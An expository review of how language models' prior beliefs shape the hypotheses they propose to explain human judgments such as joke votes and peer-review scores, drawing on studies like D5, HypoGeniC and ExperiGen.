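# Proposer bias when language models generate hypotheses about human judgments

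## What proposer bias is and where it can enter

Proposer bias is the degree to which proposed explanations reflect the prior beliefs and vocabulary of the proposer, the model or person who writes them, instead of the data. The name is a working label, and most of the literature uses "model prior". Researchers use language models to look for explanations of human judgments, such as why readers voted for some jokes and ignored others, or why reviewers scored one paper above another. A model can read a few dozen examples and write a sentence about what sets some of them apart from the rest. But it has also read a great deal about jokes and papers in training, and it may write what it would have written without the data.

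Whether such an explanation is true, whether it predicts judgments on new cases, and whether the data produced it are separate questions. "People upvote jokes with a surprising ending" may well be true, and may predict votes, even if the model would have offered it before reading any jokes. Proposer bias concerns where the explanation came from, which matters to a researcher who gathered the votes to learn something from them.

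### From joke votes to a written explanation

Reddit's r/Jokes forum, where people post jokes and other users vote on them, is a convenient source of data. *The rJokes Dataset* (Weller and Seppi, 2020) contains 573,335 posts from 2008 to 2019 with their scores. Half the posts scored 5 or less, a tenth scored 103 or more, and the highest score was 136,353. One post announces that this year's Fibonacci conference will be "as big as the last two put together" (20,930 votes). In another, the poster dreamed of being a muffler and woke up exhausted (276 votes). Weller and Seppi call votes an imperfect measure of humour, but the votes do give some contrast between jokes that a large community liked and jokes that it didn't.

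Suppose a researcher sorts the posts into a high-vote pile and a low-vote pile to find out how they differ. Both of the jokes above rest on a double meaning, so "uses wordplay" describes them both. That is little evidence of a difference until the researcher checks how often the low-vote jokes use wordplay too.

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a pipeline for this kind of question that works for any two piles of text. It proposes descriptions of how the piles differ, checks them and selects the best. The proposer was GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its prompt had room for only a few texts, so the team showed it five from each pile and had it complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". To make better use of so few texts, they trained a small classifier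 to tell the piles apart and filled many of the prompts with the texts it classified most confidently. Repeating this with different texts gave 60 candidate descriptions. The checker, a separate question-answering model, then took 400 random pairs, one text from each pile, and judged whether each candidate fitted one text more than the other. A useless description picks the right text half the time. The pipeline kept the five descriptions that did best.

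The team tried this on 54 sorting tasks for which people had already written descriptions. A smaller GPT-3 with no checker came close to the human description on 4 tasks. Adding the checker raised that to 17 with the same proposer, so selection helps a lot even when the proposer is poor. Further training of the proposer brought the number to 33, and a larger model brought it to 41, or 76%.

In a control more relevant to proposer bias, Zhong and colleagues replaced the proposer with a fixed list of descriptions they had written beforehand for training, and the checker chose from that list. The data therefore had no influence on which descriptions were proposed. On 10 tasks, the checker's choice was close to the human description. On 21 others, its choice was correlated with the right answer but meant something different, as "there is an earthquake" is correlated with "people need shelter".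 When the right explanation isn't on the list, the checker will often find a decent substitute, and you can't tell from the score that the right explanation was missing.

A year later much the same team added a stated goal to the pipeline. In the system that Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, called D5, the proposer receives a sentence about what the user wants to understand as well as samples of text. D5 also divides each pile in half. The proposer sees only one half, and the other half is held-out data, which evaluators use to test what comes out. For a candidate explanation h, the test measures its validity:

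V(h) = (average certainty that h holds in pile A) − (average certainty that h holds in pile B)

Three paid online workers supply the certainties for each text. If 40% of high-vote jokes and 35% of low-vote jokes used wordplay, and the workers were always sure, wordplay would score 0.05.

Telling the model the goal helps it find the intended difference. The D5 team built pairs of text collections with a planted difference, such as sport against art, and a more obvious one as a distraction, such as English against French. GPT-4 named the planted difference 27% of the time with the goal and a checker, 15% without the goal, and 8% without the checker. But the goal also lets the model rely on its prior, since a model that knows the question is "what makes a joke funny?" can answer from the question alone. On real datasets, the goal raised the share of proposals that raters found fully relevant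 from 52% to 79%, though a proposal can be relevant even if no data supports it.

### Prior, proposal and posterior

The model prior, q(h | task), is the probability that a model writes explanation h when it knows the task but has seen no data. One can estimate it by asking the model many times. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for peer review in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, collecting 5,000 answers to the question of what makes one paper appear stronger than another. The data-conditioned proposal, q(h | data, task), is the probability that the model writes h when its prompt also contains labelled examples, which are cases paired with the human judgment on each.

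Neither quantity is a Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after seeing the data:

p(h | data, task) ∝ p(h | task) × p(data | h, task)

The last factor is the likelihood, the probability of the observed votes if h were right. The symbol ∝ means multiplying the two factors for every h and rescaling the results to sum to one. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues describe the proposer this way, as an estimate of the posterior from the few labelled texts in its prompt. They offer this as a mental model for future research, and language model training does not force proposals to obey the formula. A model's q is also a distribution over sentences, so "uses puns" and "relies on wordplay" split the probability that a reasoner would assign to one belief. Bao and colleagues use "posterior" differently, to mean the share of paper pairs that a hypothesis explains in a model's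 judgment. These shares measure fit and need not sum to one, because several hypotheses can explain the same pair.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner also has a prior and should stay close to it when evidence is thin, so relying on a prior is a fault only when the prior weighs more than the evidence warrants. Ten jokes are thin evidence. Suppose one rule predicts the vote correctly on 60% of jokes and a rival does no better than chance. Ten jokes favour the better rule by a factor of only about 1.2 on average, and it takes about 230 to reach 100 to 1. An ideal reasoner given ten ordinary jokes in the prompt would therefore mostly repeat its prior. Choosing unusually clear cases, as the 2022 pipeline did, makes each text stronger evidence.

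### Three faults

A proposer can give too much weight to its prior, never propose some explanations, or describe a real pattern in the data with familiar words that don't quite fit it. An example with invented numbers shows how the over-weighting works.

A model might start with three hypotheses about the joke votes, giving prior probabilities of 0.70 to "uses wordplay", 0.25 to "ends with a twist" and 0.05 to "mentions a family member". Suppose the votes are 100 times as likely under the family hypothesis as under either of the others. By Bayes' rule, the family hypothesis then has a weight of 0.05 × 100 = 5, against a combined 0.95 for the other two, so its posterior probability is 5 / 5.95, or 84%. A proposer that reads the same jokes but raises the likelihood to the power 0.1 is in effect counting 230 jokes as 23. This shrinks the factor of 100 to about 1.6.

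| Invented hypothesis | Prior | Bayesian posterior | Proposer with likelihood to the power 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses wordplay | 70% | 12% | 68% |
| Ends with a twist | 25% | 4% | 24% |
| Mentions a family member | 5% | 84% | 8% |

The proposer has moved in the right direction, but by less than three percentage points. A single proposal would still nearly always be about wordplay or twists. Ten independent proposals include the family hypothesis about 55% of the time, and if it is included, a checker with access to the votes can rank it first. Sixty proposals, as many as the 2022 pipeline drew, would include it about 99% of the time.

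With a prior of 0.001, ten proposals include the family hypothesis only about 1.6% of the time, and sixty include it about 9% of the time. A proposer that followed Bayes' rule exactly would still offer it in about 61% of batches of ten, so the low prior is a problem only when combined with a weak response to the data. These figures also overstate how often real systems would find the hypothesis, because they assume that each draw is independent. Zhong and colleagues noticed that D5 sometimes offered the same finding twice in different words, for example that airline staff were rude and unprofessional and that they were rude and unhelpful.

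Selection on data can only choose among the hypotheses the proposer has generated. Some explanations have almost no chance of being proposed, and drawing more hypotheses won't help. The joke data contain a likely example. The forum grew so much that the top joke of 2008 has only 26 votes, while the top joke of 2019 has more than 100,000. The year of posting therefore strongly affects a joke's score, but a model that is shown only the text and asked what makes a joke funny is unlikely to suggest it. The model might instead propose a proxy for the year. Donald Trump is among the three most mentioned names in every year from 2016 on, so "mentions Trump" could predict votes across the whole collection even if mentioning him doesn't make a joke funnier. Weller and Seppi dropped the jokes from before 2016 when they set up a prediction task, because of the growth in votes.

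Forcing a pattern into familiar words is harder to catch. Suppose, in another invented example, that the high-vote jokes tend to open like a sincere complaint, and the reader doesn't realise they are jokes until the last line. A model might respond to that pattern but still write "uses surprise", because people who write about humour say that jokes do. That description fits most other jokes too, so a checker will find little difference between the piles and throw out the candidate, along with the real pattern behind it. If the candidate survives anyway, the researcher learns only that surprise is funny. Drawing more candidates in the same vocabulary doesn't solve this either.

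An explanation that comes from the prior can still be true, despite these faults. The prior comes from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people who know their subject, and the wordplay hypothesis may deserve its 0.70. If an explanation from the prior predicts held-out votes, those votes support it as much as they would support any other. Accurate predictions therefore don't show whether the data suggested an explanation. To find that out, a researcher can compare explanations written with and without labelled examples, as Liu, Yu and He (2025) did in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, or shuffle the votes before the proposer sees them.

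### When the proposer also checks

Everything above assumes a checker that can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. This assumption is weaker in a closed loop, where the same model, or models with similar beliefs, propose and check the explanations.

Suppose the proposer offers the explanation "the joke is clever", and the checker labels each joke as clever or not without seeing its votes. If the checker applies "clever" to roughly the jokes it would expect people to like, it is predicting the votes from its own idea of a good joke, but the explanation gets the credit. The score still depends on real votes, so the explanation would score badly if nobody shared that idea. This safeguard is lost when the checker only judges whether an explanation sounds right, or when it can see which joke won and looks for cleverness in the winner.

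An experiment in the D5 paper shows how much a model's score can differ from a human score. Zhong and colleagues had an open model, Flan-T5, write eight descriptions of the difference between two small groups of texts. The same model scored the eight, and the team trained it on the highest-scoring one. They did this for 30,000 such problems. On new problems, the model's own validity score for its descriptions rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the validity that online workers assigned rose from 0.07 to 0.10, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.02). The training did produce better descriptions, but the model's score overstated the improvement by a factor of five.

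The full D5 system, whose checker the team had trained on human ratings, shows a similar gap. The model's validity score is higher than the human score for all 13 discoveries the paper reports. For example, "mentions lack of legroom", as a difference between reviews of two airlines, got 0.38 from the model and 0.16 from people. Part of the gap is due to chance, because the system kept candidates for their high model scores, and scores selected for being high tend to be too high. The two sets of scores still ranked the discoveries similarly, with a correlation of 0.71.

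Human checkers don't always prevent circular confirmation, because they may already hold the association being tested. D5 reported that women mention children or family more often than men when describing happy moments. The team warned that workers who already associate women with family might read family into the women's texts, and so produce the finding themselves.

A result from cognitive science describes the extreme case, in which a loop runs with no outside data. In theory, a chain of Bayesian learners who each learn from data the previous one generated ends up sampling from their shared prior, whatever the starting point. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths used such a chain to measure GPT-4's priors. They asked it how long a man of a given age would live, drew a new age at random from between 1 and the answer, and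 asked again. The lifespan answers settled after two rounds, and guesses about film takings settled after eleven. A pipeline that scores its explanations against fresh human votes in every round differs from this chain, but it becomes more like one as model-written examples and model-made judgments replace those votes.

### Why human judgments are a hard case

A language model's training text seldom suggests the rule behind an arbitrary table of numbers, but it contains many explanations of why people liked a joke, an essay or an argument. When a researcher asks about human judgments, the model's prior therefore comes largely from the reasons people give for them.

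Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that the reasons people give for their judgments are often poor evidence of what caused those judgments. They proposed that people have little or no direct access to the mental process that leads to a judgment, so when they have to explain a choice, they rely on "a priori, implicit causal theories", or ideas about what would plausibly cause such a choice.

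Much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence comes from experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, experimenters gave participants painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to repeat it, giving some a good reason (the research was very important) and others a poor one (the experimenter was curious). Those given the poor reason learned better the second time and showed weaker bodily reactions, as though the shocks now hurt less, but they didn't report significantly less pain. In another, people with a fear of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own steady heartbeat. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but the two groups' reports of fear did not differ. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the investigators behind studies of this kind for the correlation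 between participants' reports and their behaviour. Three still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero.

These experiments show that people miss changes in themselves. Nisbett and Wilson go further and claim that people draw on shared theories to explain their own behavior. They reason that people answer "why" questions fluently, so if the answers don't come from watching the process, they must come from somewhere else. They add that the answers are sometimes right, when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, but that even the right answers come from the theory.

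Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that the results could reflect participants' response to cues about what the experimenter expected. They also called one of its tests confounded. When outside observers named the same causes as the participants did, Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that both groups were consulting a common theory. The objection is reasonable, because a participant who does see the cause and an observer who guesses it correctly will give the same answer. The same problem applies to language models. If a model gives the same explanation with and without the data, it may not have used the data, or the data may have supported the explanation it would have given anyway.

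The dispute continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection. This distinction is little help to someone trying to explain votes, because the explanation is supposed to identify the causes.

If Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, a model trained on human accounts will put high probability on respectable reasons and very little on causes that people don't notice or don't think plausible. A probability as low as the 0.001 in the invented example is then a realistic worry. A checker trained on the same accounts won't help much, since it will easily recognise the respectable reasons in whatever it reads.

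Human analysts also come to data with theories, and a model can occasionally correct them. Several research groups had used a well-known collection of sentences to test whether models can tell subjective statements from objective ones, which is how its creators had presented it. The 2022 pipeline described the "subjective" half as quotes from film reviews and the "objective" half as plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues checked the original paper and confirmed that the creators had taken one half from a review site and the other from plot summaries on a film database. In their benchmark, the team had counted descriptions like these as misses because they rated each description by its similarity to the accepted human one.

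## How explanations of jokes and comments change when the data are removed

Liu and colleagues compared hypotheses written with and without labelled examples on five datasets, and the two kinds predicted almost equally well. The team concluded that a model's prior determines the hypotheses it writes more than the examples do. The result is clear for the setups they tested. But the condition without examples also used labels, and the examples may have helped a little on the two datasets that record human judgments.

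### Five datasets and three methods

Only two of the five datasets record what people thought of something. One contains posts from r/Jokes, sorted into funny and unfunny, and the other contains online comments that annotators rated as healthy or unhealthy for a conversation. The labels in the other three record whether a guest wrote a hotel review or someone invented it, whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly reported seeing an object when asked a question about an image.

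GPT-4o was also the main proposer and checker. As proposer, it wrote five hypotheses for each dataset. As checker, it received a hypothesis and a new case and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a post was funny. Each dataset was half positive and half negative, so guessing would score 50%. The team averaged its main results over three random seeds.

The simplest method put 30 random labelled examples into one prompt. The second, iterative refinement, started with hypotheses generated that way. In each of three rounds, it ranked the hypotheses by accuracy on a separate validation set, then showed the model the best five along with the examples so it could improve on them.

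The third method was HypoGeniC, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*. Its new hypotheses come from the cases that the old ones get wrong:

1. The model reads a few labelled examples and writes a first bank of hypotheses.
2. For the next example, the checker predicts the label several times, using a different top-scoring hypothesis each time.
3. Each of those hypotheses gets a new score based on its record so far.
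4. If enough of them were wrong, the example goes into a pool of hard cases.
5. When the pool is full, the model reads the hard cases and writes new hypotheses to explain them. The bank keeps the highest scorers, the pool starts again from empty, and the procedure returns to step 2.

The score of a hypothesis is

r = (share of its predictions that were right) + α√(log t / n)

where n is the number of examples it has faced, t is the number the procedure has gone through, and α sets how much to favour hypotheses with a short record. Take α = 0.5 and t = 40. A hypothesis that was right on 26 of 40 jokes scores 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80. One that was right on 6 of 10 scores 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, so it ranks higher and gets more tests. Liu and colleagues ran HypoGeniC with 50 examples and a bank of five.

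### Accuracy with and without examples

These are the average accuracies over the five datasets, in percent:

| Method | Best of five, without examples | Best of five, with examples | Mean of five, without examples | Mean of five, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 68.62 | 68.56 | 62.12 | 62.72 |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38 | 70.20 | 66.76 | 66.68 |
| HypoGeniC | 68.66 | 67.18 | 63.76 | 63.04 |

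The largest gap was for HypoGeniC, which scored 1.5 points higher without the examples. Two other models gave similar results with a single prompt. The best hypotheses from Qwen2-VL, an open model, averaged 64.98% without examples and 63.80% with them. Those from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 64.40% without examples and 64.08% with them.

The two conditions also often produce similar hypotheses. GPT-4o wrote both with and without data that truthful hotel reviews tend to mention good and bad aspects of the stay. For jokes, one published hypothesis generated without data is about unexpected punchlines and its counterpart generated with data is about wordplay, but most people could suggest either without reading thirty jokes.

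### Wrong labels

A model could ignore the examples and still write something sensible, so Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o examples with flipped labels, such as unfunny posts under the heading for funny ones. They also tried random labels and examples from only one class. Compared with using no examples, accuracy mostly changed by less than 3 points. The exception was hotel reviews with flipped labels, where accuracy fell by about 4.5 points.

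When the examples were listed in two groups, flipping the labels lowered the mean accuracy of the five hypotheses from 62.72% to 59.96%. If the model had fully learned the reversed pattern, accuracy would have fallen to about 37%, which is worse than guessing. The actual drop was roughly a tenth of that size. When each example carried its own label instead, accuracy fell by less than one point.

The explanations can also change with little effect on accuracy, because two sets of hypotheses can be right equally often and still disagree about many cases. On hotel reviews, switching to hypotheses generated from flipped labels changed nearly half of the predictions, but accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. On the other four datasets, the predictions changed little.

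The team's case study on sentiment is harder to interpret. They gave GPT-4o six texts, all presented as positive, though up to five were negative. They asked it to write a hypothesis about positive sentiment and list the texts that supported it. Over 50 random seeds, it kept leaving out the negative texts, even when five of the six were negative. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the prior overriding the data. But "positive sentiment" has a settled meaning, and a person who found a complaint among texts presented as positive would also assume it was there by mistake. No such definition determines which jokes Reddit users will vote for. Reversed labels are more informative when people could plausibly have chosen either way. For example, researchers have used reversed preferences to test Inverse Constitutional AI, a method for turning choices between chatbot answers into written principles.

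### Ratings by people

Nine people compared pairs of hypotheses, one written with examples and one without. For jokes, they preferred the one written without examples in 41.5% of pairs and the other in 37.1%. The figures were 43.0% and 34.1% for hotel reviews, and 37.8% and 34.8% for comments. In the remaining pairs, they couldn't tell which was better. A language model also scored the hypotheses out of 5. It rated both kinds almost equally helpful (4.01 without examples, 3.95 with) and those written without examples slightly more novel (2.67 against 2.45).

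These ratings are weak evidence of whether an explanation fits the votes. The raters read the hypotheses beside a few illustrative examples, so they mostly judged how good each hypothesis sounded. If raters hold the shared theories that Nisbett and Wilson described, they will tend to favour the familiar reasons that a model's prior supplies.

### Labels in the condition without examples

In iterative refinement, the condition without examples removed the labelled cases from the prompt but kept the ranking. After each round, the prompt gave GPT-4o its earlier hypotheses with their accuracy on the validation set. For jokes, that set held 100 labelled posts, more than three times as many as the prompt would have contained. HypoGeniC without examples worked in much the same way, using its reward scores. So in two of the three methods, both conditions used labels and differed only in whether the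 proposer was shown labelled cases. Even with a single prompt, picking the best of five hypotheses by accuracy requires labels. The cleanest comparison is therefore the mean accuracy of all five hypotheses from a single prompt, which was 62.12% without examples and 62.72% with them.

The scores seem to have mattered more than the examples. Without examples, iterative refinement raised mean accuracy to 66.76%, from 62.12% with a single prompt. Some of that gain may have come from the extra attempts that refinement gives the model rather than from the labels. Still, adding examples to either method changed the mean by less than a percentage point. Liu and colleagues likewise note that data helped with selecting hypotheses but not with generating them. A hypothesis about jokes can therefore be kept because it fits the votes, even if the votes played no part in generating it.

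### The human judgments on their own

Averaging over five datasets hides some differences. On X-rays, GPT-4o's hypotheses were worse with examples under all three methods, by 1.4 to 2.7 points in the mean of five, and this cancels out gains elsewhere. Here is the change in that mean when a single prompt included examples, for the two datasets of human judgments:

| Model | Jokes | Comments |
|---|---|---|
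| GPT-4o | +0.4 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +1.2 | +0.5 |

All six changes are positive but small, and singling out two datasets after seeing the results makes them weaker evidence. Results for the other methods, which the team broke down by dataset only for GPT-4o, are inconclusive. With iterative refinement, examples raised the mean for jokes from 63.5% to 66.1%, but with HypoGeniC they lowered it from 60.6% to 57.6%. A test set of 308 jokes is too small to measure differences of this size reliably. These numbers fit a small benefit from the examples about as well as they fit no benefit.

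A typical hypothesis helped little in either condition. With no hypothesis, GPT-4o classified 58.8% of the jokes and 67.5% of the comments correctly. The hypotheses it wrote from a single prompt with examples averaged 59.0% and 66.9%. Only the best or the refined hypotheses clearly improved on having no hypothesis, which makes a difference between conditions hard to detect.

The checker, GPT-4o, may have narrowed the difference further. Some of its ordinary score probably came from its own sense of what is funny, which is the same whether or not the proposer saw examples. When Liu and colleagues removed any mention of humour and asked only whether a text matched the described pattern, the mean for jokes was 54% to 55%, compared with about 59% in the ordinary single-prompt test. They also showed that GPT-4o follows the hypothesis it receives. When told that a post is funny if it contains at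 least one sentence, it scored 51.1%, close to chance, but following an absurd rule is easier than separating two sensible ones.

### Thin evidence, or a good prior

Thirty jokes are still weak evidence. On average, they favour a rule that is right 60% of the time over a useless one by a factor of only about 1.8. A hundred jokes favour it by a factor of about 7, which should start to help. Yet when Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples from 10 to 100, on jokes and on X-rays, the hypotheses did not improve and sometimes got worse. The team notes that models often handle long prompts badly. If that is the reason, the model may have failed to use helpful evidence in the extra jokes.

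The prior may also be right on familiar tasks. The idea that truthful hotel reviews are balanced appears again in *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to HypoGeniC led by a different Liu. A model proposed it after reading summaries of research papers, and HypoGeniC proposed it after reading labelled reviews. In such a case, removing the data should not make the hypothesis worse.

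### Tasks where data helped

The original HypoGeniC paper does not include a no-data baseline. Zhou and colleagues compared the full procedure with stopping after the first bank of hypotheses. The updates added 5.8 points on hotel reviews, 8.1 on predicting which of two headlines got more clicks, and 7 on predicting which of two tweets got more retweets. Because the first bank also came from labelled examples, these gains measure only the effect of the updates.

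Zhou and colleagues consider whether the models already knew the answers. They reply that, without hypotheses, the models did poorly on the tasks, and that some of the hypotheses don't appear in the research literature, such as the one that truthful reviews mention weddings or other special occasions. The second point is weak because a model can get an unpublished idea from general knowledge, and a person asked to spot real hotel reviews might well think of weddings too.

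*Literature Meets Data* includes the missing baseline, labeled "no data" in the table, in which the model wrote hypotheses from the task description alone. The scores are the percentage of correct answers on cases from a different source than the training examples.

| Task | What the label records | GPT-4o mini, no data | GPT-4o mini, HypoGeniC | Llama 3.1 70B, no data | Llama 3.1 70B, HypoGeniC |
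|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Genuine or invented | 68.7 | 75.2 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Stories (AI examples by Llama) | Human or AI author | 49.0 | 81.7 | 50.7 | 78.7 |
| Stories (AI examples by GPT-4o mini) | Human or AI author | 53.0 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 78.0 |
| Pairs of short texts | Which one annotators found more persuasive | 86.1 | 82.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Reddit posts | Whether annotators saw stress | 65.0 | 76.6 | 66.2 | 75.5 |

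Data raised the average by about 12 points for GPT-4o mini and 13 for Llama. The gains were largest for AI-written stories, where hypotheses generated without data were close to useless. In the two tasks based on human judgments, data added 9 to 12 points for stress but didn't help with persuasion, where Llama gained nothing and GPT-4o mini did worse.

Persuasion was easy for these models, which scored over 80% without any hypothesis, perhaps partly because the researchers had dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed. For stress, adding three labelled posts to the prompt, with no hypothesis, raised GPT-4o mini's score from 64.6% to 75.0%. The examples may mainly have shown the model how annotators distinguish stress from ordinary complaint, which can't be determined from general knowledge.

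These results do not necessarily contradict those of Liu, Yu and He, because the two comparisons measure different things. The follow-up gave HypoGeniC at least 200 examples and kept 20 hypotheses, while Liu, Yu and He used 50 examples and kept five. The follow-up also tested its no-data hypotheses without first using labels to rank them, so the gap includes everything that labels contribute through selection. Both sets of results would make sense if much of the benefit of labels comes from selecting hypotheses, although neither study tested that separately.

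The main purpose of the follow-up was to add more prior knowledge. One of its methods revises hypotheses by alternating between summaries of research papers and the cases that current hypotheses got wrong. Another merges hypotheses from the literature with hypotheses from the data. The best combination beat data alone by an average of 3.37 points and literature alone by 15.75, so relying on prior knowledge does not hurt prediction when the data can correct it. Hypotheses from the literature alone did slightly worse on average than those the models wrote from the task description.

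Tests with planted rules show that models can also learn a rule that their prior doesn't favour. However, in *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the best methods recovered only 38.8% of such rules as the tasks got harder.

### A system that runs its own tests

Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, went further and had a model test each hypothesis statistically before accepting it. Their system, ExperiGen, has two agents. The Generator receives a summary of the dataset with five randomly chosen observations and proposes a hypothesis. The Experimenter turns the hypothesis into a measurable feature, such as whether an argument cites a source. It has a language model mark each text for that feature, then writes and runs code for a statistical test that can hold other variables constant.

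The Generator gets back a p-value, an effect size and advice, and can revise the hypothesis a few times. The system uses a stricter significance threshold when it allows more revisions. Accepted hypotheses go into a bank, and the Generator is prompted to make its next proposal different from those already there.

In one variation, the team gave the Generator a description of the dataset's structure but no observations. On news headlines, where the task is to predict which of two got more clicks, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 58.6%, and the number of statistically significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 5. On hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 65.3%, and the number of significant hypotheses fell from 16 to 4. The team had chosen headlines because models already do about as well on that task without examples as with them, and reviews because examples help a lot there.

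This is better evidence than the HypoGeniC comparison that a proposer benefits from seeing cases, because the variation changed what the Generator saw but not the Experimenter's tests. It doesn't show that the human judgments caused the gain. A model can also learn from five headlines what the texts look like, which helps it propose features that vary among them, and Sengupta and colleagues say that testable hypotheses require concrete observations. Shuffling the clicks while leaving the headlines in place would separate the two effects. The size of the gain on hotel reviews is also uncertain. In a comparison of different Generators, the paper reports 71.0% for what appears to be the same full system, and using that figure would make the gain from observations about 6 points instead of 20.

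ExperiGen found some patterns that people seldom offer as reasons. On r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their opinion, the first people to respond succeeded in doing so 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later responders. Someone asked what makes an argument persuasive would probably talk about its content. However, the dataset included posting times, so the Generator could have proposed timing from a list of the variables alone.

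The statistical tests also detect hypotheses that predict well for the wrong reason. In speeches from the US Congress, "I ask unanimous consent" predicted that the speaker was a Republican. But the phrase is associated with the majority party, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When the Experimenter took the session into account, the phrase no longer predicted the speaker's party, and in sessions with a Democratic majority it was associated with Democrats.

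In a live test with a large consumer brand, a web form based on one of ExperiGen's hypotheses drew 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the existing design. The new form was centred and had a soft shadow. The result is strong evidence that the new design worked, but a web designer might have suggested it without seeing any data.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Liu, Yu and He's comparison on models released in 2026. Their work first appeared in December 2024, and all three of its models date from that year. ExperiGen ran mainly on Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, which are also well behind current models. When Sengupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a stronger Generator, OpenAI's o3, accuracy on headlines rose from 67.1% to 70.2%. They didn't run each Generator without data, so the improvement could come from a better prior or from better use of the observations.

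*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (November 2026) has a similar design. In one condition a model proposes hypotheses directly, and in another it first sees the results of 100 real experiments. The hypotheses are about which changes to a neural network improve its accuracy, and a model's prior on that subject depends much less on the reasons people give for their own judgments.

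## What a model expected and what it found in peer-review scores

Peer reviewers give written reasons along with their scores, so a researcher can compare a model's explanations with the ones reviewers gave at the time. Bao and colleagues compared the factors a model predicted would matter before it saw any papers, the explanations it proposed after reading papers with their scores, and what the reviewers had written. They concluded that reviewers reward storytelling more than they admit. The study shows that a model proposes different explanations once it has read real papers, but it is weak evidence about why reviewers gave the scores they did.

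### From 26,731 papers to 20 hypotheses

The papers came from 46 computer science conferences and workshops. Bao and colleagues paired papers from the same conference whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation, and drew 5,000 pairs at random for the main experiment. Full papers would not fit in the prompt, so a language model first condensed each one into a long summary with fixed headings, such as "contextual background" and "mentioned impact". The search then went as follows:

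1. The proposer, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads 50 pairs, is told which paper scored higher, and writes five hypotheses about why the other paper did worse.
2. A checker takes each hypothesis and each pair and answers whether the higher-scored paper is superior in that respect. Its prompt leaves out the scores. It votes three times, and the more confident votes count for more.
3. The proposer reads 50 pairs that no hypothesis has fitted so far and writes five more hypotheses, which must differ from the earlier ones.
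4. The search stops when fewer than 5% of pairs remain unexplained.

It stopped after four rounds, with 20 hypotheses that covered 97% of the pairs.

To measure the prior, the team asked o3-mini for four rounds of five hypotheses without showing it any papers. They did this 250 times, which gave 5,000 hypotheses. GPT-4o then looked for each of the 20 data-based hypotheses in the no-data runs, and also labelled which of the 20 the human reviewers had mentioned. These are the ten hypotheses for which the first two measures differ most:

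| Fault in the lower-scored paper | No-data runs that include it | Pairs it fits | Reviews that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not theoretically rigorous | 92% | 18% | 57% |
| Too little testing of robustness | 84% | 28% | 53% |
| Poor balance of theory and practical impact | 68% | 20% | 60% |
| Over-engineered design | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| Missing implementation details | 44% | 18% | 5% |
| Unclear place in the related literature | 30% | 65% | 50% |
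| Too little on social and ethical aspects | 18% | 55% | 2% |
| Presentation too complicated | 14% | 50% | 45% |
| Little contact with neighbouring fields | 6% | 77% | 1% |
| Requires a lot of background knowledge | 2% | 59% | 7% |

The first two columns measure different things. The 92% is how often the model offers rigour as an explanation, and the 18% is how often the checker found the higher-scored paper more rigorous. Bao and colleagues describe the results as a shift from rigour towards storytelling and positioning in the literature. But the model proposed rigour in the first round, with 50 scored pairs in the prompt, so seeing data did not stop it from proposing rigour.

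The first round looks a lot like proposer bias. Its five hypotheses turn up in 51% of no-data runs on average but fit only 13% of pairs. The five from the last round turn up in 27% of no-data runs and fit 63% of pairs. If the scores had guided the first proposals, those proposals should have fitted more pairs, unless the checker was unusually strict about them.

### Bias as a diagnostic instrument

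Bao and colleagues want to use the bias in language models, which most other work tries to remove. A model trained on what people write learns the standards they profess, and perhaps also the ones they apply without saying so. It gives the professed standards when asked in general what makes a good paper, but it may apply the unstated ones when it has to compare real papers, much as psychologists' association tests bring out attitudes that people would deny if asked directly. For this to work, the model has to share the reviewers' habits, but it doesn't have to be fair or even correct.

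Bao and colleagues find some support for the argument in outside surveys, in which social science reviewers put more weight on a study's framing than on its methods. They also respond to the worry that publishing unwritten rules would help people game them, arguing that researchers at elite institutions already know the rules, so secrecy mostly hurts everyone else. They suggest the same approach for hiring and college admissions.

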